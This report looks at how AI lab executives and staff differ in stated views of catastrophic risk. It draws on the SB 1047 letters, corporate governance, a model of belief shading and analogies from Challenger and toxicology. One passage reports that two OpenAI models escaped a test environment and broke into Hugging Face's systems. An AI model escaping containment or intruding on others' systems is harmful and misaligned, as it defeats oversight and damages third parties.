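# Risk views of frontier AI lab leadership and technical staff

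## Who the insiders are and what it means for them to disagree

Leaders and technical staff at the leading AI companies have often taken different public positions on how dangerous the technology is. In September 2024, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement in favour of SB 1047, a California bill on safety testing for the most powerful AI models. They wrote that such models might soon widen access to biological weapons and lead to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it later that month. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* cites the San Francisco Standard's count of 37 signers who then worked for a company opposing the bill, with 19 at Google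 DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. These 37 may have feared the technology more than their bosses did, or they may have feared it equally but spoken more freely or had a higher opinion of the bill.

Catastrophic risk here means the chance that AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control, or harm of similar scale. Everyone quoted on it below works or has worked close to the technology, but they are not all the same kind of source.

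### The companies

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Nearly all the evidence comes from five of these labs, whose legal structures affect who may speak for them and who gains when they do well.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it finished turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to its stockholders. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the corporation. OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly, and Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that the company plans no listing before 2027.

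Anthropic, which makes Claude, is also a public benefit corporation. Seven former OpenAI colleagues founded it in 2021. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had closed its initial public offering at $83 a share.

Google DeepMind is part of the listed company Alphabet and has no stock of its own. Meta, also a listed company, trains its models in-house, and its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, holds most of the votes. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, became part of his rocket company SpaceX in 2026, some months before SpaceX went public. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz call Anthropic the first frontier lab to go public, which is true only if you exclude labs that are part of larger listed companies.

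Three of the five have very similar official purposes. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a study of corporate structure at the leading AI companies, quotes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each promising to benefit humanity, and OpenAI's charter says its "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity. Staff who dissent can therefore appeal to their company's stated purpose. A researcher at Anthropic who wants slower training can quote the company's certificate of incorporation, whereas an engineer at an oil company who wants less drilling is arguing against the business.

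### Leadership and technical staff

Leadership means founders, chief executives and others with the authority to commit the company to decisions such as opposing a bill, delaying a model or signing an accord with the White House. Technical staff are the researchers and engineers who have no authority to speak or decide for the company. Authority is the dividing line because it differs most reliably between the two groups. Their duties, knowledge and pay also differ, but only by degree.

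Anthropic's allocation of authority is the easiest to see among the labs because the company had to describe it to investors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, lists several classes of stock. The seven co-founders hold one Class F share through a joint company, and that share carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. Other employees receive Class E shares, which vote only on certain limited matters. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. There is some dispute about how independent the trust remains. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) quotes the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried, who thinks that changes made before the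 offering "watered down" the trust's authority but did not remake the company's governance. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees side with them. On that reading, staff have some formal power at Anthropic, but only when they act together and alongside the founders.

The groups also have different duties. Executives and directors owe legal duties to the company, and at a public benefit corporation the directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Both executives and directors also answer for what the company tells investors. Researchers owe their employer competent work and confidentiality, and readers do not usually take their posts on X for company policy. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*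 (Curi, 2026) describes "largely freewheeling" rules under which researchers praise their own work, attack rivals and comment on the AI race. This freedom has limits, and OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

It is harder to say which insiders are better informed. Staff who train and test the models see their failures first-hand, and often see an unreleased system long before the public does. Executives see less of any single experiment but more of the wider context, such as the finances, security reports from other teams, talks with governments and what rivals tell them in private. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that employees at several frontier companies think executives have lost touch with how severe the safety problems are. This is only the employees' account,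 given anonymously, and an executive could reply that a researcher on one team has lost touch with everything else. Both groups may also not know what the models are doing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

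Pay does not separate leaders from staff cleanly. Each of Anthropic's seven founders held an estimated stake of nearly $20 billion at the offer price, according to Gulf News' *Who are the seven founders worth nearly $20b each after Anthropic’s IPO?*. But the listing also enriched many ordinary employees, and according to Curi, the hiring contest of 2025 pushed offers to a few top researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Staff who hold shares or share-like rights in their employer also lose money if a safety law or a pause lowers the company's value. People differ in the size of their stake and in how easily they could find another job. Researchers with the rarest skills could find one immediately, which gives them unusual leverage over their bosses.

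Some people belong to both leadership and technical staff, or to neither. Chief scientists such as Jakub Pachocki at OpenAI and Shengjia Zhao at Meta direct research for a whole company. In July 2026 both signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement in which more than 1,200 lab employees asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary. Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, also signed, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of his co-founders. A count of "staff signatures" that includes these people therefore includes managers.

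At Anthropic, one person can be both leadership and technical staff. Chris Olah works as a scientist, leading the company's interpretability research, which examines what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. He is also one of the seven founders who share the controlling vote, and he signed the SB 1047 letter. Judged by authority, he is leadership, whereas a team lead with no power to commit the company is technical staff, however senior. Rob Keele, who signed the same letter as head of legal at xAI, was never technical staff.

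Views vary among both leaders and staff, even when it is clear who belongs to which group. In 2024 Musk backed SB 1047, calling it a "tough call", while OpenAI fought it. Anthropic asked for amendments and got some, then took no position on whether the governor should sign the bill, as Fortune (2024) reported. An OpenAI employee who signed the letter was therefore defying their employer in a way that an Anthropic employee was not. Most staff at the opposing companies signed nothing, and they could have held any view from terror to indifference. Safety researchers, whose job is to look for ways the models go wrong, may also see the risks differently from engineers who make the models faster or cheaper.

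### What there is to disagree about

Insiders can disagree about whether the danger is real, how likely it is, what should be done, and who should do it. People often confuse these disagreements. A headline that "AI workers rebel" suggests that the workers see a danger their managers deny, but the two sides may instead disagree about a liability clause or about whether a state or the federal government should write the rules.

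Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is an example of insiders agreeing about the danger of AI but not about the remedy. Amodei, the chief executive, had published an essay on pacing the frontier, and the company's alignment lead, who works on making models do what their developers intend, quoted it with the comment that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Judging by their public statements, the two held much the same view of the risk. Yet The Irish Times reported that some Anthropic employees wanted the company to slow its training of new models, and Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not pace itself alone, because it thinks most of the measures work only if the whole industry adopts them. The argument for waiting is that a lab that slows alone gives the lead to less cautious rivals, and the objection is that every lab can give this reason,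 so none slows. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company might hold back "even when it costs us" and pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to allow for more security, so the disagreement is partly about how much to slow down and when.

The separation is not always this clear. Mills also found insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI who agreed that nobody yet knew how to control the most advanced internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. This disagreement about remedies is also one about risk, because someone who expects a technical solution in time also expects a lower chance of catastrophe and will naturally ask for milder measures. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" he had talked to did not want a pause.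 Their signatures show that they want the option of a pause, but not how likely they think it is to be needed.

### Belief, statement and position

A private belief is what a person thinks the risk is, whether or not they say so. A stated risk view is what they tell a given audience the risk is. A policy position is what a person or company wants done about it. Only statements and positions leave a public record, so beliefs have to be inferred, which is most of the difficulty in comparing leadership with staff.

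How much a stated risk view reveals depends heavily on its audience. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* highlights the prospectus's warning that AI could evolve beyond the ability of "humans to understand and control". That is stark for a share offering, but a prospectus must list material risks and lawyers go over every word, so the line is weak evidence of how worried any one executive is. Mowshowitz, by contrast, complains that the document mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. A researcher who speaks to a reporter anonymously has fewer reasons to soften her view, though she still has an audience and perhaps a cause to promote.

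Inferring a belief from a policy position is just as risky. Meta told lawmakers that SB 1047 would "deter AI innovation", and Google said it would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation. None of these objections is about how dangerous the models are. An executive who put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten could sincerely have made all of them if he thought the bill was badly drafted. Similarly, an engineer who thought catastrophe very unlikely could have signed in support of the bill solely because it would have protected employees who spoke up about risks, although the statement that staff signed did say that severe risks might come soon.

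### Why two insiders might say different things

The simplest explanation for disagreement among insiders is that they hold different beliefs. Two people can look at the same test result and come away with different levels of alarm, because they weigh the evidence differently or started from different assumptions. Insiders may also disagree only because they have seen different information. In that case, the gap should narrow when both sides learn of the same incident.

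Financial pressure is the effect of the speaker's or the company's financial interests on a statement. It can change only what people say, or it can also change what they believe, as they come to think what suits them. Public-facing pressure comes from speaking for a company to investors, customers, lawmakers or the press, and would exist even for an executive with no shares. It does not always push towards reassurance. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, told The Irish Times that he agreed with the company's preference for safety over money but thought it might put off some investors. The same preference helps the company with lawmakers and recruits.

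OpenAI's change of policy on regulation shows how hard it is to tell these apart. By October 2026 the company had moved from resisting regulation to backing a transparency bill in Illinois and, at a late stage, an auditing bill in California. Curi heard three accounts of why. Researchers and other employees said they had helped push the company there. An OpenAI spokesperson gave an explanation based on information, crediting what the company was seeing in its own technology and how quickly its capabilities were advancing. People close to the companies said that executives had adapted to a political backlash and preferred to shape regulation now that some of it looked inevitable. All three accounts may be true, and OpenAI would have endorsed the same bills in each case.

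Selection can make groups differ in their views without anyone changing their mind or their words, because the groups differ in who joins, stays, wins promotion, signs or answers. People who think the technology is too dangerous to build mostly do not take jobs at the labs. Some who come to think so leave, and those who rise to run a lab are presumably able to live with the risk. The 37 employees of opposing companies who signed in 2024 were self-selected, as were the sources who spoke to Mills. Resignations must sometimes leave behind staff who are less worried than the people who left, but staying at a lab is poor evidence that a person is not afraid of what it is building. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, several colleagues who kept their jobs publicly endorsed his warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic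 researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

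## How money and a public role can change a stated risk view

Suppose an executive at a frontier lab says in public that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, and an engineer at the same lab says 18%. The engineer may be more worried, or the two may be equally worried and the executive may have more to lose by saying so. A small illustrative model, devised for this comparison with invented values, distinguishes these cases and shows why an outsider cannot tell from the two figures alone which one is real.

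### Shading a statement

Call the speaker's private belief p and the risk they state s, both as probabilities. Speakers dislike saying what they do not believe, out of honesty or for fear of looking foolish later, and in the model this dislike grows with the square of the gap between s and p. The number k is the weight they give it. Stating a high risk also has a net cost, c for each unit of stated risk, which is whatever the speaker loses by sounding alarmed (a customer, a promotion, some of the value of their shares) less whatever they gain. The speaker chooses s to maximise

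−k(s − p)² − c·s

The slope of this expression with respect to s is −2k(s − p) − c. Setting the slope to zero gives the best choice, since for positive k the curve is an upside-down parabola and its flat point is its peak. Rearranging gives

s = p − c/(2k)

The speaker states their belief minus a discount of c/(2k). The discount doubles when the cost c doubles and halves when k doubles. If the speaker gains by sounding alarmed, c is negative and the discount becomes a premium.

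Let k be 1 for both people, so that each states the risk they believe minus c/2. Suppose both believe the risk is 20%. If c is 0.20 for the executive and 0.04 for the engineer, she says 10% and he says 18%, and pressure accounts for the whole gap of eight percentage points. Now suppose c is 0.04 for both, but the executive believes the risk is 12% and the engineer believes it is 20%. They again say 10% and 18%, but this time the whole gap comes from their different beliefs.

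To separate the two cases, an outsider needs a comparison in which p stays the same while c changes. If one person speaks to two audiences, subtracting one statement from the other cancels p and leaves the difference between the two discounts. The same subtraction works for a person's named and anonymous answers, or for statements a person makes while employed and after leaving.

Each of these comparisons can go wrong. Anonymous surveys usually reach different people from those who speak by name, so the difference between their answers isolates the effect of anonymity only if a researcher decides at random who gets it. People often leave a lab because their belief has changed, so a change in what they say after leaving may partly reflect that. They may also still own shares or want a job at another lab, so leaving may not remove every incentive to adjust their stated view. And if two audiences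 push a speaker in the same direction, comparing what the speaker tells each one won't reveal the pressure they have in common.

The formula also suggests that small pressures may have no effect. A speaker in the model gains c²/(4k) by shading p instead of stating it exactly, which is 0.01 for the executive and 0.0004 for the engineer. The executive's c is five times the engineer's, but her gain is 25 times as large. If people find even a minor untruth slightly unpleasant, the engineer would give his real number while the executive would still shade hers.

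In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for misstating what one wants because of social pressure, and "knowledge falsification" for misstating what one believes, which is closer to the case here. In both, p stays the same and only s changes. Kuran also described an effect that the equation leaves out: the risk of speaking depends on how many others have already spoken. The first engineer to sign a letter against the company's position takes a much greater risk than the five-hundredth. Widespread private alarm can therefore go almost entirely unspoken, then become public quickly once a few people speak. Kuran used this to explain why the collapse of the East European regimes in 1989 surprised almost everyone, including their opponents.

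### When the belief itself shifts

Motivated reasoning changes p itself, before the executive states her view. She comes to believe that the risk is 10% because that is a comfortable belief for someone in her job, and then reports it honestly. This fits into the model if p is written as q − d, where q is what she would believe if she had nothing at stake and d is the shift. Her statement is then q − d − c/(2k). Paying her to be accurate raises k and shrinks the last term, but it doesn't change d. A friendlier audience or a promise of anonymity doesn't change d either.

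Bargaining experiments provide good evidence that a person's role can change what they believe. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had 98 MBA students negotiate a lawsuit in which a plaintiff sought $100,000 after a collision between a motorcycle and a car. The researchers randomly assigned each student to be the plaintiff or the defendant, and both sides read the same 27 pages of facts and testimony. Each pair had 30 minutes to agree on a payment, and each side paid $5,000 for every five minutes without a deal. If they failed to agree, the plaintiff received the amount a judge had awarded after reading the same file.

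Before bargaining, the students guessed the judge's award, and the researchers rewarded close guesses. The award was $30,560. In the 26 pairs who guessed and bargained right after reading the file, plaintiffs guessed on average $21,783 more than defendants. Neither side had better evidence or a reason to guess wrong on purpose, so the most likely cause of the gap is that the students had read the file as plaintiffs or as defendants.

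The other 23 pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their gap was $4,676 and was no longer reliably positive or negative. They also settled 96% of the time, compared with 65% for the first group. Listing weaknesses worked much better than telling people about the bias. In earlier experiments that Babcock and colleagues describe, participants who were told about the bias expected it in their opponents but not in themselves, and their guesses did not improve. So a chief executive or safety researcher offers weak reassurance by saying that they know about motivated reasoning and have corrected for it.

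Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review a series of such studies and trace the bias to selective evaluation of information. An earlier version of the experiment found that bargainers who knew their role settled less often. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated it in a computer laboratory and got largely similar results. Stark and Milyavsky, who ran a similar exercise with 468 law students, note that lawyers and law students are on average prone to overconfidence and self-serving judgments of fairness when they represent a client. Something similar may happen to people who speak for a company, even if they own no stake in it.

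Conditions in the experiment differ from those in a frontier lab. The students were playing for course grades, while lab insiders may have a fortune at stake, which would suggest a larger bias. But the judge's award was a single number based on a short file, and researchers who work with a model every day have far more evidence to restrain their bias. Lab staff are also not assigned to their roles at random. The bias could also go either way. An engineer with valuable shares has a motive to believe all will be well, whereas someone who has built a career on warning about AI, or has given up a salary over it, has a motive to believe the danger is real.

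### Reasons to play risk down, and reasons to play it up

Most accounts of financial pressure on the labs assume that voicing alarm harms the speaker's interests. An executive who tells lawmakers that her product could kill large numbers of people invites rules on the product. She also gives anyone who later sues the company evidence that it knew of the danger. Hospitals, banks and some investors may prefer a company that sounds calmer. An employee faces similar but smaller consequences, mostly through colleagues, managers and the value of their equity.

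Some critics think the leading labs benefit from talking about catastrophe. In their view, such talk advertises the product, because a system that might escape human control must be very powerful. It also helps recruit researchers who care about safety, and it builds support for rules that a rich company can afford and a small rival cannot, since an audit or a legal team costs about the same whether a company earns millions or billions. This last effect would be a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

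Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large companies were stoking fears of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. That month Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for the same purpose. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. These critics had interests too, as Meta was giving away its models and stood to lose from limits on doing so, and Sacks is a venture capitalist.

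Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, answered Ng by pointing out that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, which would make little sense if big companies had invented it. The timing also counts against the critics, because Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, was writing about machine intelligence as a threat to human survival in early 2015, before the company existed. And if the labs talked about risk to burden small competitors, they should have liked SB 1047, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

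Some opponents of the bill argued that it could have hurt open-source projects without ever applying to a small company, because it would make developers liable for what others did with a freely downloadable model. The critics' case also doesn't require anyone to be lying. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that both Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally on Sundays, supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. A lab executive can likewise sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and also benefit from a rule meant to make it safer, so lawmakers would still have good reason to check whom a proposed rule would hurt.

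How to read a statement of worry about AI risk depends on whether voicing alarm hurts or helps the speaker. If it hurts them, they are more worried than they say, and if it helps them, they are less worried than they say. Staff who sign a letter supporting a bill their employer opposes are more plausibly understating their worry, because the letter gets the publicity while they face the trouble at work. For a chief executive, it depends on the audience. The same sentence may lose her money with a cautious corporate buyer and earn her goodwill in a Senate hearing.

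### Rocket engineers and toxicologists

Other industries have had the same kind of split, in some cases with better measurements. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers at NASA put the odds of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while management put them at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, he noted, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions in all and lost two shuttles, so the engineers were about right.

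Feynman offered two explanations, which match the two halves of the model. Managers may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep the money coming, which would be pressure on s. Or they may have sincerely believed their figure, which he thought would show an almost incredible failure of communication with their own engineers. He did not claim to know which explanation was correct.

Some of Feynman's details suggest a shift in p. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints, in one case to a third of the ring's radius. In tests, a ring had failed only when cut to a full radius, and officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning. The officials used the safety-factor argument among themselves when deciding whether to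 fly, which they would not have needed to do if they had only wanted to reassure Congress.

Engineers disagreed about the shuttle's risk with each other as well as with managers, and the manufacturer's engineers were far more optimistic than NASA's. For the main engines alone, engineers at NASA's Marshall center put the chance of failure at 1 in 300, while engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, put it at 1 in 10,000. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Feynman collected the engineers' views after the accident, which may have raised their estimates of the risk.

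Feynman criticised the shuttle programme but made an exception for its flight software. A separate group checked the software as a hostile customer would, and he found no sign there of the gradual self-deception he saw elsewhere. The group was doing roughly what the MBA students did when they listed the weaknesses in their own case.

Toxicologists come closer to a controlled comparison, because researchers asked people in different jobs the same question. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive Toxicology*, surveyed members of the US Society of Toxicology. One statement was that if a study shows that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans. Researchers then repeated the survey in Canada, as Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, in *Intuitive Toxicology II*, report, and in Britain, as Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1996), in *Evaluating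 Chemical Risks*, report. These are the shares who agreed:

| Country | Industry | Academia | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Canada | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| Britain | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |

Industry respondents stated the lowest risk in every survey, though the gap was smaller in the two later ones. They were answering a researcher's questionnaire, not speaking to investors or regulators, so there was probably little pressure on the views they stated, and the gap probably reflected a real difference in belief.

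Answers to a second question make motivated reasoning look more likely. The surveys asked, without mentioning cancer, whether animals' reactions to a chemical reliably predict human reactions. In Britain, 51.7% of industry toxicologists agreed, compared with 36.9% of academics. When the question specified that an animal study had found cancer, industry agreement was 22 points lower and academic agreement was slightly higher. *Intuitive Toxicology*, a shorter account of the American survey by Neil (Kraus's later surname), Malmfors and Slovic, describes the same pattern, with industry experts trusting animal tests somewhat more than their colleagues did in general, but less when the result counted against a chemical.

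A person with a stake would behave that way, but there are more innocent explanations. British government toxicologists, who had no product to defend, also became much less trusting when the question mentioned cancer, with agreement falling from 50.0% to 35.2%. Of all the British respondents, 85.5% agreed that animal cancer studies overestimate the risk to humans because some effects occur only at high doses, and people who run such tests for a living may know this best. In Canada, agreement with the general statement was nearly equal across the three groups. Women, who rated almost every hazard higher than men did, made up 38.1% of the British academics and 22.9% of the industry staff. Fewer than four in ten members replied to the Canadian and British surveys. Slovic and colleagues conclude that the effect of affiliation is real but that its causes are hard to separate.

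*Judgments of Chemical Risks* (Mertz, Slovic and Purchase, 1998) compared 19 senior managers at a large British chemical company with British toxicologists, using similar questions. The managers saw lower risks than the toxicologists as a whole, but their views resembled those of toxicologists in industry and government. Academic toxicologists saw higher risks. Nineteen people at one company are weak evidence, but if AI labs were similar, leaders and engineers would mostly agree, and the wide gap would be between people inside a lab and experts outside it.

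### What each explanation predicts

Public letters can test whether staff hide their views because speaking out is risky. If they do, more of them should sign when signing becomes safer, even without new evidence about the technology, for example when the company has no position on the issue or an executive has signed first. If staff differ in their beliefs or information, signatures should follow events such as a serious incident and come disproportionately from the teams that see the models fail. Motivated reasoning would lead to disproportionately few signers among those with the most equity, even where the letter accepts anonymous signatures. Selection is hard to rule out with any letter, because nobody counts the people who read it and agreed but did not bother to sign.

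Investors can sue a company for leaving a risk out of its prospectus, so playing risk down is more dangerous there than in a speech. If executives normally play risk down, the prospectus should sound graver than their speeches and interviews from the same months. It should sound calmer if they normally exaggerate risk, because they gain little by exaggerating to securities lawyers. Lawyers' caution makes this comparison harder to interpret, and the comparison cannot detect motivated reasoning, since a company can only disclose risks that its managers believe in.

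Anonymous surveys should remove most of the discount c/(2k). If leaders and staff differ in named statements but not in an anonymous survey, that would be good evidence of pressure. If the gap remains, it reflects belief, motivated or otherwise, or a difference in who replied. A survey could also copy the bargaining experiment by asking a random half of respondents to write down the weak points in their lab's safety plan before they estimate the risk. If that raised the estimates of people with large stakes more than those of others, motivated reasoning would be the most likely explanation.

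When someone resigns, the timing of any change in their stated risk view can help explain it. Someone who had been holding back should sound more alarmed within weeks of leaving, and more so if they have sold their shares and signed no agreement restricting what they say. Someone whose job had shaped their beliefs should change their view slowly, if at all, as their old reasons for optimism fall away. If new information led someone to resign, their concern should have grown before they left, and they should be able to name what caused it. If selection explains the differences between leavers and stayers, those who leave will have been the more worried people all along, and their former colleagues' views will not change when they go.

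## The SB 1047 letter and the companies' positions

In late summer 2024, leaders and staff at several frontier labs stated their views of SB 1047 in writing within three weeks of each other. Because both groups were judging the same public text, outsiders can compare their views more directly than in most other disputes and check their claims against the bill.

### What the bill would have required

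Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, and both houses had approved the final version by 29 August. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, where that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further) took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

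Lawmakers wrote the bill's duties around "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model that did something criminal with little human oversight. The definition covered similarly serious harms, but not harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

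Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build the ability to promptly shut down the copies it still controlled, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown, and the developer had to publish a copy, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test it, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and hold the model back if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would have needed an outside audit every year from 2026, and would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general.

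A less noticed clause would have been especially useful for comparing leaders with staff. Each year the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign a statement to the attorney general assessing how large the critical harms from the company's models could be and the risk that the company's protocol would fail to prevent them. An executive risks little by distorting a figure in an interview, and much more by distorting one in a signed statement to a law enforcement officer.

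If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. The attorney general could also have sought damages and court orders. In deciding whether a company had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the company followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of its rivals.

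The whistleblower section was the part of the bill that most directly affected the people who later signed the employees' letter. It barred developers from using contracts to stop employees from warning the attorney general or the state labor commissioner, and from punishing employees who did. The protection covered warnings about any of the company's models, including those too small for the rest of the bill to cover, even if the company had broken no law. Contractors, unpaid safety advisers and corporate officers all counted as employees. The bill did not protect people who took the same warnings to a newspaper.

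Lab staff had already helped shape this section. In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google published a letter calling for a right to warn the public. They complained that existing protections covered only illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The Markup reports that the Assembly's privacy committee recommended stronger whistleblower clauses the same month. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who led the committee, said she had helped add them because insiders reported feeling muzzled by their exit agreements.

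### What the companies objected to

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener on 21 August to oppose the bill (OpenAI, 2024). He said OpenAI supported the bill's aim of making sure that companies develop and deploy frontier AI safely, but he objected to California regulating it. Kwon argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle. If states competed with those agencies for scarce specialists, he argued, both would end up with too few. He also warned that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. He wrote that states could usefully regulate narrower issues, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

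Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is slightly unfair, because Kwon objected to having the attorney general and a new state board enforce it. But he did not argue that the testing, the shutdown ability or the audits were unworkable, or claim that the harms were unlikely.

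Anthropic (2024) sent Governor Newsom a letter on the same day, signed by Amodei, that reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In July the company's state policy lead, Hank Dempsey, had offered to support the bill if lawmakers amended it. He wanted it to punish companies for causing catastrophes instead of policing them beforehand (Los Angeles Times, 2024). Lawmakers made many of his changes, including dropping a proposed state division that would have issued safety guidance, but rejected many others. Amodei judged the result "halfway" between the original bill and the one Anthropic had wanted. He thought its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but added that the company was "not certain of this".

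Amodei favoured the bill mainly because he thought it would make companies more honest about safety. Some had no safety protocol, others were vague about theirs, and nothing stopped any of them from misleading the public about their test results. He also thought that tying a company's liability to the quality of its protocol would give it a reason to write a good one. But he worried that the rules for auditors were ambiguous and that the attorney general could seek a court order before any harm had happened, and he objected to "overly expansive whistleblower protections that are subject to abuse".

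That last objection shows that leaders' and staff's interests can differ even at a company friendly to the bill. Anthropic, which liked the bill most, was the only lab to raise such an objection in its letter. The Markup found that Google, Meta and Microsoft said little in their lengthy letters about the bill's whistleblower clauses. Google declined to discuss the clauses, and an OpenAI spokesperson replied only that company policy already protected employees' right to raise issues. These companies may have had no objection, or they may have seen that arguing publicly against protecting whistleblowers would look bad.

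Google and Meta sent their letters earlier, in June, before the August amendments. Alice Friend, Google's head of AI and emerging technology policy, told legislators that the bill would undercut innovation without doing much about known risks and harms, according to the newsletter *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). Rob Sherman, a vice president at Meta, said his company shared the goal of developing the most capable models safely, but he thought legislators would be "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and placing unrealistic duties on companies that give their models away, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

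Meta's complaint about free models had some basis in the bill's text, even after the amendments. If a stranger had downloaded one of Meta's covered models and spent $1 million training away its safeguards, the spending would have fallen below the $10 million threshold, so the altered version would legally have remained a derivative of Meta's model. Meta would then have had to show that, before release, it had taken reasonable care against such tampering. A company that sells access to a model kept on its own servers faces much less of this risk. Meta therefore had a larger financial reason than OpenAI to oppose the bill, but its objection was fair regardless of that interest.

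Musk, whose company xAI would also have been covered by the bill, wrote in August that California should probably pass it, and said he had wanted AI regulation for over 20 years. He was also suing OpenAI and trying to catch up with it, so a law that burdened every large developer threatened him less than it threatened OpenAI. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to support the bill, which would make its competitors adopt protocols it already had. That interest doesn't make Amodei's argument wrong, but it means that lab leaders who supported the bill were not necessarily acting against their companies' interests.

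The most direct challenge to claims of danger came from outside the labs. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), signed by trade and policy groups, dismissed the critical harms as "theoretical" and noted that nobody had yet misused a frontier model to cause mass casualties. It also cited a study that found language models posed no existential threat because they cannot learn new skills by themselves. Google and Meta both belong to NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies. Their membership doesn't prove that they approved the wording, but a trade association can make arguments that its members would find awkward to make themselves.

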